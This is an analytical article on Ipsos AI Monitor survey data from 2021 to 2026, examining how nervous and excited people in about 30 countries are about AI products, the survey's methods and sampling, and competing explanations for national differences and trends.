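# Nervous and excited about AI products: what the Ipsos AI Monitor found

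## The two questions and who answers them

In spring 2026, on average across 32 countries, 50% of adults agreed that products and services using artificial intelligence (AI) make them nervous, and 51% agreed that these products and services make them excited. The figures come from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a survey that the market-research company Ipsos runs about once a year. Ipsos calls the two feelings the "Worry" and the "Wonder" of AI, and its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes them as nearly equal.

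The Monitor began as a survey for the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds a yearly meeting in Davos. Ipsos interviewed people in 28 countries in late 2021, and both organisations published the results on 5 January 2022. Nervousness was a side issue then. The headline finding in Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) was the gap between rich and emerging economies. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) focused on trust. In it, Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, argued that people must understand what AI is and does before they can trust it. Most of the survey's eight statements dealt with understanding, trust and changes to daily life. Only one expressed a bad feeling, and it drew the least agreement, at 39%.

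Four more rounds, or waves, followed in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, with none in 2022. Ipsos sometimes calls the first survey its 2022 monitor, after the publication date, so the 18-month gap between the first two waves is easy to miss.

### What people agree or disagree with

According to Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the 2021 questionnaire introduced the subject as products and services using AI, then defined AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". The question "How much do you agree or disagree with the following?" came next, followed by a list of statements that included "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous".

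Ipsos added the matching statement, "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited", in 2023, so *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) lists its change since 2021 as "N/A". The Monitor has no figure for excitement from before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can't show whether excitement rose or fell when ChatGPT came out.

It is unclear whether later respondents got the same definition of AI, because the question text beside Ipsos's 2023, 2024 and 2025 charts has only the agree-or-disagree part. Ipsos may have kept the definition and stopped printing it, or it may have dropped the definition between 2021 and 2023. Dropping it would complicate the comparison, because the nervous share jumped over the same interval. But a new introduction probably can't account for the jump. All the statements sat under the same introduction, and in the 24 countries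 that Ipsos compares across the two waves, agreement with the other six repeated statements rose by between 1 and 7 points on average, while nervousness rose by 12. It is also hard to see why leaving out a definition that mentions robots would make people more nervous.

Ipsos counts people as agreeing whether they agree "very" much or "somewhat", so the combined percentage doesn't show how strongly they feel. A country could move from mild to severe nervousness without any change in the share counted as nervous. Ipsos sometimes reports strong agreement separately. In 2025, it reported that 79% wanted companies to disclose their use of AI and that 40% felt so strongly. But its charts of nervousness and excitement show only the combined figure. The people not counted as nervous don't all disagree with the statement, either. In 2024, 50% agreed that AI products make them nervous, 41% disagreed,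 and 9% gave neither answer.

Respondents rate the two statements separately, so a person can agree with both, one, or neither, and the two shares need not add up to 100%. In 2025 they added up to 137% in Thailand and 75% in Japan. The 2026 shares, 50% and 51%, could come from a public split into two camps or from one in which many people hold both feelings, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

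Both statements also concern "products and services", a much narrower subject than AI itself. The surrounding statements cover personal data, discrimination, daily life, and whether the benefits of such products exceed their drawbacks. A person who expects AI to end in catastrophe decades from now but likes the translation app on their phone can truthfully disagree that AI products make them nervous, while someone who has never thought about long-run risk can agree because their bank replaced its call centre with a bot. The nervous share is therefore a poor measure of public fear of advanced AI, and could overstate or understate it.

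Even the products are vague to many of the people answering. In 2025 only 52% said they knew which types of products and services use AI, a figure that has hardly moved from 50% in 2021. For much of the sample, then, the two statements record a reaction to the phrase "artificial intelligence" more than a verdict on anything they have knowingly used. (Not knowing where AI is may of course be a reason to be nervous.)

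### The five waves

The table gives the percentage of respondents who agree with each statement (the nervous share and the excited share), averaged over countries. The figures for the two middle years and the year after them come from the 2023 slides already mentioned, Ipsos (2024), and Ipsos (2025).

| Wave | Fieldwork | Countries | People interviewed | Nervous share | Excited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
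| 2021 | 19 November – 3 December 2021 | 28 | 19,504 | 39% | not asked |
| 2023 | 26 May – 9 June 2023 | 31 | 22,816 | 52% | 54% |
| 2024 | 19 April – 3 May 2024 | 32 | 23,685 | 50% | 53% |
| 2025 | 21 March – 4 April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | 53% | 52% |
| 2026 | Spring 2026 | 32 | – | 50% | 51% |

Both January 2022 announcements also give the first wave's sample size as 19,054 in their closing notes. This looks like a typo, because eleven samples of about 1,000 people and seventeen of about 500 add up to about 19,500.

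The countries surveyed change from wave to wave. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia took part in 2021 but not in 2023, when Indonesia, Ireland, New Zealand, Romania, Singapore and Thailand joined. In 2024 China returned, Switzerland joined and Romania left. China and New Zealand dropped out in 2025. A change in the average can therefore come from a change in which countries were surveyed, so a sound comparison between waves uses only the countries present in both.

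### An average of countries

Ipsos's headline number, which it calls the "global country average", is the mean of the country results, so each country counts equally whatever its population. If one country has 100 million adults, 30% of them nervous, and another has 10 million, 60% of them nervous, the country average is 45%. That figure describes the typical country. The share of all adults in the two countries who are nervous is 33%, or 36 million of 110 million.

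Ipsos itself says the average is "not intended to suggest a total result". Headlines about what "half the world" feels contradict that warning. The average gives India and Ireland equal weight. South Africa is the only African country in any of the four waves from 2021 to 2025, and China, with about a sixth of the world's population, appears in only two.

The average gives countries the same weight even when their sample sizes differ, so it isn't the share of respondents either. In 2025, for example, Japan and Hungary counted equally, although Ipsos interviewed about 2,000 people in Japan and about 500 in Hungary.

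Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reprints the Monitor's results in its yearly survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the nervous share for 2025 as 52%, up 2 points from the year before, while Ipsos gives 53%, up 3. The difference is probably due to rounding. The mean of the 30 country percentages that Ipsos published for 2025 is exactly 52.5, so a tiny difference in the unrounded data could push the rounded figure either way. The same calculation for 2024 gives 50.4, so the rise was about 2 points.

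### Who is in the samples

Ipsos interviews people entirely online, on its Global Advisor platform, in every market except India. It recruits about 1,000 people in each of the larger markets and about 500 in each of the others. Most samples cover ages 16 to 74, and a few start at 18, 20 or 21. Only the Indian sample includes people aged 75 and over.

In countries where nearly everyone is online, Ipsos treats its sample as representative of the general adult population under 75. In 2025 that held for 17 of the 30 countries:

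- the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and in Europe Great Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Hungary.

In another 12 the sample is more urban, more educated or more affluent than the country, and Ipsos advises reading the results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population:

- Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Ireland, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye.

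Ipsos weights each sample towards the latest census by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting can't add people who are not on the panel. For example, a farm worker without a computer is left out, and a city-dweller of the same age and sex represents them instead.

This lean probably distorts the excited share more than the nervous share. In 2023, 59% of people with higher education were excited about AI products, against 47% of those with the least education. The gap between high and low incomes was similar, at 61% against 50%. Nervousness barely varied, with every education and income group between 51% and 54%. With those gaps, if a sample had 30 percentage points too many people from the most educated group and 30 too few from the least educated, the excited share would be nearly 4 points too high and the nervous share about 1 point too high. This estimate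 is rough because it assumes that people who are offline feel the same as similar people online, and they may well be less excited. Leaving out people over 75 also raises the excited share more, because excitement falls steeply with age (64% in Generation Z, 38% among Baby Boomers in 2023) while nervousness barely changes.

India is a special case because Ipsos changed its survey method there. In 2021 it surveyed about 500 Indians online, as it did people in other countries. Since 2023 it has interviewed about 2,200, some 1,800 of them face to face and only 400 online; Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) describes the Indian fieldwork as "mostly face-to-face". The newer sample has no upper age limit and covers a large part of urban India, including smaller towns, but not the countryside or the poorest classes. People may answer an interviewer differently from an online form,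 and face-to-face interviews also reach different people. Ipsos leaves India out of its own comparison between 2021 and 2023, and the change in method is a reason to leave it out of any other trend that starts in 2021. The method may also affect comparisons between India and other countries in a single year. In 2024, 18% of Indian respondents gave neither an "agree" nor a "disagree" answer on nervousness, twice the average, although the figure was 21% in Japan, where the survey was entirely online.

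### How large a difference has to be

Ipsos reports the precision of its online polls as a "credibility interval" of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and plus or minus 5 points for a sample of 500 (4.8 in its January 2022 slides). A margin of error strictly applies only to random samples. Ipsos's panel members volunteer, so it uses a statistical model instead to estimate how far the sample's answer may lie from the population's. Its intervals are slightly wider than the textbook margins for random samples of these sizes, which are 3.1 and 4.4 points at the usual 95% level. They account for chance variation in who is sampled, but not for a panel that leans towards city-dwellers with degrees.

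When two samples are compared, their errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For two countries with 1,000 respondents each, that is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. For two countries with 500 each it is about 7, and for one of each size about 6. The same thresholds apply when comparing a single country from one year to the next. Sweden's nervous share rose from 53% to 56% between 2023 and 2024, but with 500 respondents, a change that small could be sampling error. With 30 countries in the survey, one or two can be expected to cross the threshold each year by chance, so a jump in a single country should be checked against another wave before anyone tries to explain it.

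The global country average is much steadier, because errors in different countries partly cancel out. Combining the 2025 sample sizes in the same way gives an uncertainty of a little under 1 point for the average, and a little over 1 point for the change between two waves. A 1-point move is noise or rounding. A move of 3 points or more in the same set of countries is worth taking seriously, unless Ipsos has changed something that affects every country, such as the questionnaire. A 2-point move is harder to judge. When the nervous share went from 52% to 50% in 2024, Ipsos called the drop "well within the margins", which is true for a single country but overstates the uncertainty of a 32-country average. Ipsos was still right to discount the drop, because China, where only 34% were nervous, had just rejoined the survey, and the fall was about 1 point in the 30 countries present in both years.

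## An even average of very different countries

Across the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in 2025, an average of 50% of people were nervous about AI products and 51% were excited. Only Germany and Spain had both shares between 45% and 55%. The averages are close because countries that lean one way offset those that lean the other. The nervous share was larger in 15 countries and the excited share in 14, with India tied at 65%.

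The results in Ipsos (2026) also vary widely between countries. The last column of the table is the excited share minus the nervous share, in percentage points.

| Country, 2026 | Nervous share | Excited share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67% | 26% | −41 |
| Australia | 67% | 36% | −31 |
| New Zealand | 65% | 40% | −25 |
| United States | 64% | 33% | −31 |
| Great Britain | 62% | 29% | −33 |
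| India | 63% | 79% | +16 |
| Thailand | 61% | 77% | +16 |
| Singapore | 58% | 61% | +3 |
| Malaysia | 53% | 71% | +18 |
| China | 40% | 83% | +43 |
| Japan | 31% | 47% | +16 |
| Israel | 30% | 39% | +9 |

The first five countries are mainly English-speaking, a group Ipsos calls the Anglosphere. Nearly two-thirds of people there are nervous and far fewer are excited. In China the pattern is nearly reversed. Indians and Thais are about as likely as Americans to be nervous but more than twice as likely to be excited. In Israel and Japan, both feelings are less common than average.

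The excited share minus the nervous share can mislead when read alone. It is +16 points in India, Thailand and Japan, though India's nervous share is twice Japan's. Ipsos's Japanese press release, *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (PR Times, English version, 2026), presents Japan as a country where excitement outweighs anxiety. This is true only because so few Japanese are nervous, as their excited share is 4 points below the world average.

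The share of people in a country who are nervous about AI products is at most weakly related to the share who are excited. The correlation is about −0.16 across the 32 countries of 2026 and −0.14 across the 30 of 2025. It would be close to −1 if nervousness and excitement were opposite ends of one scale. A country's nervous share accounts for less than 3% of the variation in excited shares, and with this few countries, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.35 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. The slight negative correlation in 2025 also depends on the five Anglosphere countries, and without them it is +0.19. An explanation of why countries differ in excitement may therefore not explain why they differ in nervousness.

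The regional averages also vary widely. North America (Canada and the United States) is 65% nervous and 29% excited, Europe 50% and 39%, Latin America 47% and 56%, and Asia-Pacific 52% and 64%. Europeans are much less excited than people in Asia-Pacific, but their nervous share is 2 points lower and equals the world average. The figures therefore don't support including Europe when Ipsos, in its summary of the 2026 results, names Europe and North America as places where people are more likely to feel nervous.

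Asia-Pacific's small lead in nervousness comes from Australia and New Zealand. With them included, the excited shares of the region's ten countries average 64%, the same as the published regional figure, so Ipsos evidently counts both in the region. Without them, the other eight average 48% or 49% nervous, about the same as Europe, and 71% excited. Those eight also differ from one another, and Ipsos (2026) says in its summary of the Asian results that the region is "not moving in one direction".

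### Translating "nervous" and "excited"

Some of the differences between countries could come from translation. The English version of the Japanese release says that 31% feel "anxious", while the English-language report says "nervous". If the Japanese questionnaire also uses a word closer to "anxious", people in Japan answered a slightly different question from people in Canada. The statement about excitement is hard to translate into Spanish. The Ipsos report in Spanish uses "me ponen" for "make me", which goes naturally with "nervioso", but "excitado", the obvious cognate of "excited", often means agitated or sexually aroused. A translator has to choose a word closer to "enthusiastic" or "thrilled", and more or fewer people might agree with either than with the English word.

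Comparing countries that share a language gives a rough idea of how much translation affects the results. In 2025, the share of people nervous about AI products in Spanish-speaking countries ranged from 46% in Argentina to 60% in Chile, and the share excited about them ranged from 43% in Argentina to 66% in Peru. Translation can't explain gaps that large unless Ipsos words the statements very differently from one Spanish-speaking country to the next.

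English-speaking countries also look wary of AI in a survey that doesn't use the word "nervous", so that word does not explain the Ipsos result. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. According to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, 50% of Americans were more concerned and 10% more excited, and other English-speaking countries were close behind.

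Japan is harder to judge. Its respondents are less likely than most to agree even with statements that aren't about emotion. In 2025 it had the lowest share of people who said they had a good understanding of what AI is (41%) and the lowest share who wanted companies to disclose their use of AI (66%). A general reluctance to agree probably matters more than the choice of one word. Either way, a gap of 4 or 5 points between two countries with different languages is too small to support a theory, whereas the gap between Canada and Japan is 36 points.

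### Trust in government

People in different countries felt differently about AI even before ChatGPT. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that the four themes in the title were more common in some countries than in others. Events since late 2022 therefore probably don't fully explain the national differences.

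In 2025 Ipsos added questions to try out a few explanations, including one about whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average 54% did, but in the United States only 31% did, the lowest share of any country. Ipsos suggested that this could explain some of the nervousness there. It also noted that many of the most excited countries have high trust.

Booth (2025), in the Guardian report *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds*, wrote that people in English-speaking countries were more nervous and less excited than people in the European Union's largest economies, and that the split appears to correlate with trust in governments to regulate the technology. FlowingData (2026), a blog about data and charts, similarly linked Southeast Asia's high excitement to trust.

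The Guardian's comparison holds up for the countries in it. In the five Anglosphere countries of 2025, an average of 64% were nervous and 41% trusted their government to regulate AI. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain the averages were 48% and 49%. The trouble starts with other countries:

| Country, 2025 | Trust government to regulate AI | Nervous share | Excited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 58% | 67% |
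| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 80% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Ireland | 49% | 64% | 41% |
| Germany | 49% | 46% | 45% |
| South Korea | 46% | 40% | 69% |
| Japan | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| United States | 31% | 64% | 38% |

Across the 30 countries, there was almost no correlation between trust and nervousness (+0.04). Leaving out Japan, an extreme case that could hide a relationship among the others, only moves the figure to about −0.15. Singapore had the most trust and an above-average nervous share, while Japan had almost as little trust as the United States and the lowest nervous share. Ireland and Germany had equal trust, but Ireland's nervous share was 18 points higher.

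Trust in government to control AI correlates much more strongly with excitement (+0.71) than with nervousness, contrary to the popular theory that Western publics are nervous because they lack that trust. South Korea and Türkiye are the main exceptions, with high excitement and below-average trust.

It is also unclear what the trust question measures. CRN Asia's *Asia loves AI. Governing it is a different story* argues that Southeast Asia's means of governing AI lag behind its enthusiasm. If so, the region's high trust does not reflect approval of existing regulation. Europe also suggests that trust may not track regulation, since the European Union has a comprehensive AI law, but in 2025 only 42% of the French and 49% of Germans trusted their governments to regulate AI. Wary publics may well demand regulation, so strict rules could accompany low enthusiasm without causing it.

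A related theory is that nervousness comes from distrust of companies and of the technology itself. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) attributes British nervousness partly to a "trust deficit". It reports that 37% of Britons trust companies using AI to protect their personal data, compared with an average of 47%, and 38% trust AI not to discriminate, compared with an average of 55%. Japan and India again don't fit the theory. In 2025, 31% of Japanese and 66% of Indians trusted companies with their data, but Indians were more than twice as likely to be nervous.

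### Expected economic gain

In 2025, Ipsos instead called the economic outlook "perhaps the most compelling reason" for the differences in enthusiasm, because people in the most positive countries were much more likely to expect AI to improve their national economy. In Singapore, 57% expected this, as did 54% in Thailand and Malaysia, compared with 20% in Belgium and Canada.

The correlation between expecting economic improvement and being excited is +0.84, the strongest of those tested here. The correlation between expecting economic improvement and being nervous is +0.10, so the economic theory, like the trust theory, does not explain nervousness.

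The two theories are hard to separate, because the countries that trust their governments on AI are mostly the ones that expect it to help the economy (the correlation between those answers is about +0.86). One way to separate them is to compare countries that are alike on one measure and differ on the other. In each of Peru, Poland and Argentina, 61% trusted their government to regulate AI. But 43% of Peruvians expected AI to help the economy, compared with 32% of Poles and 36% of Argentines. Peruvians were also more likely to be excited about AI products, at 66%, compared with 49% in Poland and 43% in Argentina.

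A partial correlation makes the same comparison across all 30 countries at once. Economic expectations have a correlation of about 0.6 with excitement when trust is held constant, while trust has almost no correlation with excitement when economic expectations are held constant. Thirty countries is a small sample for this calculation, but the economic theory clearly fits these figures better.

The correlation may not explain anything, because it may show one attitude measured twice. "AI will improve our economy" and "AI products excite me" are both opinions about AI, and a person who is keen on AI for any reason will probably agree with both.

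South Korea also doesn't fit the theory well. In 2026, 74% of South Koreans were excited, yet only 14% expected AI to improve the job market and 55% expected it to make it worse. Britons had nearly the same expectations about jobs, at 14% and 56%, but only 29% were excited. The theory also has limits in explaining nervousness. Most people in both China (77%) and India (65%) expected AI to help the economy, but 40% of Chinese and 63% of Indians were nervous.

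Fear of losing their own jobs also doesn't seem to be the main reason people in English-speaking countries are nervous about AI. In Britain 22% expected AI to replace their job within five years, as did 23% of workers in Australia and New Zealand, compared with an average of 35% across 32 countries. Worry about the wider job market is a more likely explanation, but South Koreans worry about it a lot and are still excited about AI.

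### National wealth, age and the status quo

National income is a more promising explanation because it doesn't depend on what people think of AI. The gap between emerging and rich economies was already wide in 2021. According to the World Economic Forum, about 80% of people in China and Saudi Arabia expected AI to change their lives, compared with less than half in Canada, Germany, France, the UK and the US.

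More recently, an Economics Observatory article compared answers to an Ipsos question about AI's benefits and drawbacks with income per head. In every country below about $36,000 a head, adjusted for local prices, people expected more benefits than drawbacks. Richer countries were the most cautious, except Singapore. The article takes three possible reasons from a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries. Poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for missing skills. Workers in richer countries may know more about the dangers of information technology. And generative AI automates service tasks, which are a larger share of the work in rich countries.

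All three reasons are plausible but, according to the article, hard to test. Sampling may also explain part of the income pattern. In 2025 a majority was excited in 13 countries, and in all of them except South Korea the sample leaned towards city-dwellers or better-off people. This probably shifted the results by only a few points, too few to explain the 47-point gap between Thailand and Belgium.

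A country's income doesn't reliably predict how nervous its people are, though. In 2025, 65% of respondents in India and 64% in Canada were nervous, compared with 29% in Japan, which is also a rich country.

Ipsos found that the differences between countries do not mostly follow median age, even though poorer countries tend to have younger populations and young people are more excited. South Korea, for example, has one of the oldest populations in the survey and is also one of the most excited countries.

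By 2026, Ipsos considered the split between emerging and developed economies too easy an answer. It proposed that countries differ in whether people want to protect the status quo or change it. The thought seems to be that a disruptive technology appeals to people who want things to change and threatens people who have something to lose. This would account for rich exceptions and poor ones, provided someone measured the desire for change separately. The 2025 questionnaire has no such question. Without one, it is tempting to infer the desire for change from the excitement, and then the theory can't fail. Singapore is at least a puzzle for it. Singaporeans are rich and unusually trusting of their government on AI, so they would seem to have a good deal to protect, but 61% were excited in 2026. (The 58% who were nervous fit the theory better.)

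openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* looks for older causes. It describes a Chinese culture that celebrates science and large-scale engineering, from a state television series on how nine nations became great powers to blockbusters based on Liu Cixin's science fiction, and contrasts these with American stories of technological doom. On this account, Chinese enthusiasm includes a fear of national weakness, which a survey statement about nervousness over AI products wouldn't measure.

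*Stanford Survey Reveals 'Great Divide' in Global AI Optimism* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has pointed out a similar divide over gene editing, with more trust in Asia than in the West. If Buterin is right, theories about AI regulation or AI and jobs are too narrow, and a theory would need to explain how countries feel about new technology in general. However, the comparison concerns optimism, so it doesn't explain the nervousness in India and Thailand.

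### Countries and individuals

Even if one of these country-level correlations were perfect, it wouldn't show what shapes individuals' attitudes. Inferring individual-level relationships from country-level ones is known as the ecological fallacy, and two of the patterns above show how badly it can go wrong.

Richer countries are less enthusiastic about AI, but among individuals, high earners are more often excited about it than low earners. They also report more benefit from AI at work. In 2026, Ipsos found that 70% of workers in high-income households said AI had saved them time, against 54% in low-income ones. Higher personal income therefore does not appear to explain why richer countries are less enthusiastic.

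Age is strongly related to individuals' concern about AI, but the pattern doesn't appear when countries are compared. In every country that Pew surveyed in 2025, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be more concerned than excited. In Greece, the figures were 59% and 18%, according to Economics Observatory. A researcher who had only country averages and median ages could easily conclude that age is irrelevant.

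Two explanations of why high-trust countries are excited about AI would produce the same country averages. People who trust their government might feel safe enough to enjoy AI. Or trusting and distrusting people within each country might be equally excited, and something else, such as fast economic growth, might raise both trust and excitement across the whole population.

A 2024 study of individuals in Thailand, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews, found that people's trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on how much they trusted the government overall. That fits the idea that trust carries over from institutions to technology. But the study concerns AI that the state runs, and a person can trust a government chatbot and still be nervous about AI products or unexcited by them.

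Ipsos could test the theory directly, because the same people answered the 2025 questions about trust, nervousness and excitement. It would need to compare, within each country, the share of people who are nervous or excited among those who trust their government and among those who don't. Its 2025 charts plot trust against nervousness only as country totals.

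## When nervousness rose, and what has moved since

The average share of respondents who were nervous about AI products rose from 39% in late 2021 to 52% in mid-2023, and has stayed between 50% and 53% in the three survey waves since. Nearly all of the rise happened in those 18 months, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year into them.

### The jump between 2021 and 2023

Ipsos reported the rise in nervousness from 2021 to 2023 as both 13 points and 12 points in the same set of slides. Both figures are right. The 13-point figure is the difference between the published averages, which cover 28 countries in 2021 and 31 in 2023. The 12-point figure covers only the 24 countries with comparable surveys in both years, where the average rose from 39.0% to 50.7%. The first figure is larger because the three countries that left the survey (China, Russia and Saudi Arabia) had averaged 36% nervous,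 while the six that joined averaged over 55%.

The 12-point figure is therefore the better measure, though the 13-point figure has been cited more widely, including in Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index.

Nervousness rose in all 24 countries, as Ipsos pointed out a year later, but by very different amounts. The table shows the nervous share in eight of them.

| Country | 2021 | 2023 | Change, 2021–2023 | 2025 |
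|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 26% | 50% | +24 | 44% |
| France | 32% | 52% | +20 | 50% |
| Australia | 51% | 69% | +18 | 67% |
| Great Britain | 50% | 65% | +15 | 61% |
| United States | 52% | 63% | +11 | 64% |
| Spain | 48% | 51% | +3 | 51% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | +3 | 29% |
| South Africa | 52% | 53% | +1 | 47% |

Sampling error could explain the rises in South Africa, Spain and Japan, and perhaps those in Colombia, Türkiye and Malaysia, which were 6 or 7 points on samples of about 500. In the other 18 countries, the rise was too large for sampling error to explain. A country's starting level is a poor predictor of how much nervousness rose there, since Australia and South Africa began 1 point apart and ended 16 points apart.

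In Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI*, David Elliott, a director of Ipsos Australia, said that AI "has long had an image problem" in Australia. That could explain why Australians are more nervous than other people, but it can't explain an 18-point rise in nervousness in 18 months, because the problem already existed in 2021.

The rise was much more even across groups within the population. The nervous share went up by 13 points among men and 12 among women, and by 10 to 14 points in every income and education group. It also rose among people without jobs. These figures use all the countries in each wave, so they are about a point too high.

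As nervousness rose, agreement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks also rose, by 3 points in the same 24 countries. In France, where nervousness rose by 20 points, this agreement went from 31% to 37%.

### The case for ChatGPT as the cause

Two Ipsos waves can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of everything else that happened in those 18 months. Pew Research Center (2026) provides a narrower interval. It has asked US adults its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old. By the start of August 2023, it was 52%.

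So in the United States the change came after the release, and the image generators from earlier in 2022 can't have had much effect on their own. Ipsos found 63% of Americans nervous by early June 2023. If the two measures moved together, most of the change happened in less than six months.

But there was a lot of AI news in those six months. Prominent researchers signed public warnings about AI in March and May 2023, the second during Ipsos's fieldwork. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for most of April, which may partly explain why nervousness rose most in Italy, although it rose nearly as much in France, which had no such ban. Most of this news would not have existed without ChatGPT, but the survey results don't distinguish people who tried a chatbot and found it unsettling from people who only read alarming stories about one.

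Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, found that the proportion of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled. They surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and about 1,500 in mid-2023, asking about the use of AI in seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. The fall in acceptance was statistically significant for four of the seven kinds of decision. Baumann and colleagues describe this as an association with the boom in generative AI, because a before-and-after comparison can't show that the boom caused it.

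Ipsos may have dropped the definition of AI from its question between 2021 and 2023, which could have affected the answers. Both surveys also help address this doubt. The Swiss researchers gave the same definition in both waves and still found a shift. Pew Research Center dropped a definition after its 2021 survey, and the concerned share moved by only 1 point.

There is no true comparison group. The closest is China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT and the nervous share rose only from 30% in 2021 to 34% in 2024. But China had its own chatbots by 2024, and the share moved just as little in South Africa, which did have ChatGPT. ChatGPT and the attention it brought to AI are still the most likely cause of the jump, but the differences between countries suggest that its effect depended heavily on local factors that nobody has established.

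Changes in excitement are harder to date because Ipsos did not ask about it in 2021. The nearest substitutes are poor and point in different directions. Agreement about benefits rose slightly, which suggests that excitement might have risen too, but the share of Americans more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10% between Pew Research Center's 2022 and 2023 surveys. Pew's share can fall because people become more worried, even if they are no less excited.

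### The same countries since 2023

The published averages suggest that nervousness fell by 2 points between 2023 and 2026, and excitement by 3. But China and Israel are in the 2026 average and not in the 2023 one, and Romania is only in the earlier one. A like-for-like comparison, here also leaving out India, goes as follows for nervousness:

1. The 2026 average is 50% across 32 countries, so the country percentages add up to about 1,600.
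2. Taking away India (63), China (40) and Israel (30) leaves 1,467 for the other 29 countries, an average of 50.6%.
3. In 2023 the percentages for the same 29 countries added up to 1,499, an average of 51.7%.
4. The change is a fall of 1.1 points.

For excitement, the same steps give 53.2% in 2023 and 49.3% in 2026, a fall of 3.9 points. Because the published 2026 averages are whole numbers, each result could be off by about half a point. India's survey method has been the same since 2023, so it could arguably be included here. Including it would make the falls about 1 point for nervousness and 3 points for excitement.

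New Zealand missed the 2025 wave. Excluding it and, again, India leaves 28 countries that took part in all four waves from 2023. The last column covers the 24 countries with data going back to 2021.

| Wave | Nervous share, 28 countries | Excited share, 28 countries | Nervous share, 24 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | not asked | 39.0% |
| 2023 | 51.3% | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| 2024 | 50.4% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
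| 2025 | 52.1% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| 2026 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 49.6% |

Nervousness has moved up and down by a point or two and is now roughly where it was in 2023, more than 10 points above its 2021 level. Excitement has not risen in any wave, and its fall of nearly 4 points is well beyond sampling error. About half of that fall came in the last year, when nervousness also dropped by about 2 points.

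The two feelings were nearly tied in 2026 mostly because excitement had fallen. Some of the largest falls since 2023 were in Britain, from 42% to 29%, and Canada, from 37% to 26%. In India, excitement rose from 66% to 79%.

In the 28 countries, the share of people who agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 54% in 2023 to 56% in 2025, while the share excited about them fell by nearly 2 points. People may be getting used to products they still find useful.

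### Making the world more nervous, or past the peak

Ipsos titled its 2023 results "AI is making the world more nervous". The title fairly described the previous 18 months, except that "making" implies AI caused the change. But Ipsos also said the jump in nervousness suggested that the public was "increasingly concerned" about being harmed by AI "as it evolves", which sounds like a continuing trend. AI has evolved a great deal since then, and the share of people who are nervous has not risen.

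By 2024 Ipsos was asking whether nervousness had peaked as people got used to AI, or had only reached a plateau before rising further. It raised the question again in its 2026 report, under the heading "Peak nervousness?". The 2025 average is the highest so far, but in the 28 countries it is less than 1 point above 2023, too little to count as a separate peak. The small fall in 2024 reversed within a year, and the 2-point fall in 2026 could too. Part of the 2026 fall comes from Türkiye, where the nervous share dropped from 58% to 48%. Canada reached its highest figure yet, 67%, and the United States has been at 64% for three waves in a row.

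Concern in Pew's American series also appears to have leveled off. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows an increase since 2021, but all of it came before August 2023. This supports the Ipsos pattern because it comes from a separate survey, which equips people without home internet to take part. However, the survey covers only one country and asks about the use of AI in daily life, not about AI products.

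According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb*, young Americans are still becoming more worried and less excited about AI. The national figure for concern has not changed since 2023, so concern must have eased a little among at least some older groups.

Ipsos also stated in 2026 that nervousness was higher in every market than in 2021. This is nearly true, but Türkiye appears to be an exception, at 48% in both years. South Africa would also have been an exception in 2025, when its figure was 47%, 5 points lower than in 2021.

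### Whether the divide deepens

Ipsos headlined its 2026 results "The Wonder vs. Worry Divide Deepens", but wrote just below that attitudes "haven't shifted much" since the arrival of ChatGPT. If the divide means the gap between the average shares of people who are excited and who are nervous, it has closed. In the 28 countries, excitement led by more than 2 points in 2023, and the two are now level.

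The headline makes more sense as a statement about countries. In 2023 the excited share averaged 40% in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and 69% in Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. By 2026 the averages had fallen to 33% and 66%. The gap between the groups grew from about 30 points to 33, which could be sampling error. If India is added to the Asian group, the gap grew by about 6 points, which is probably more than chance. This is some evidence that countries are diverging, but much of it depends on India, whose results vary widely from year to year.

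### Optimism and anxiety rising together

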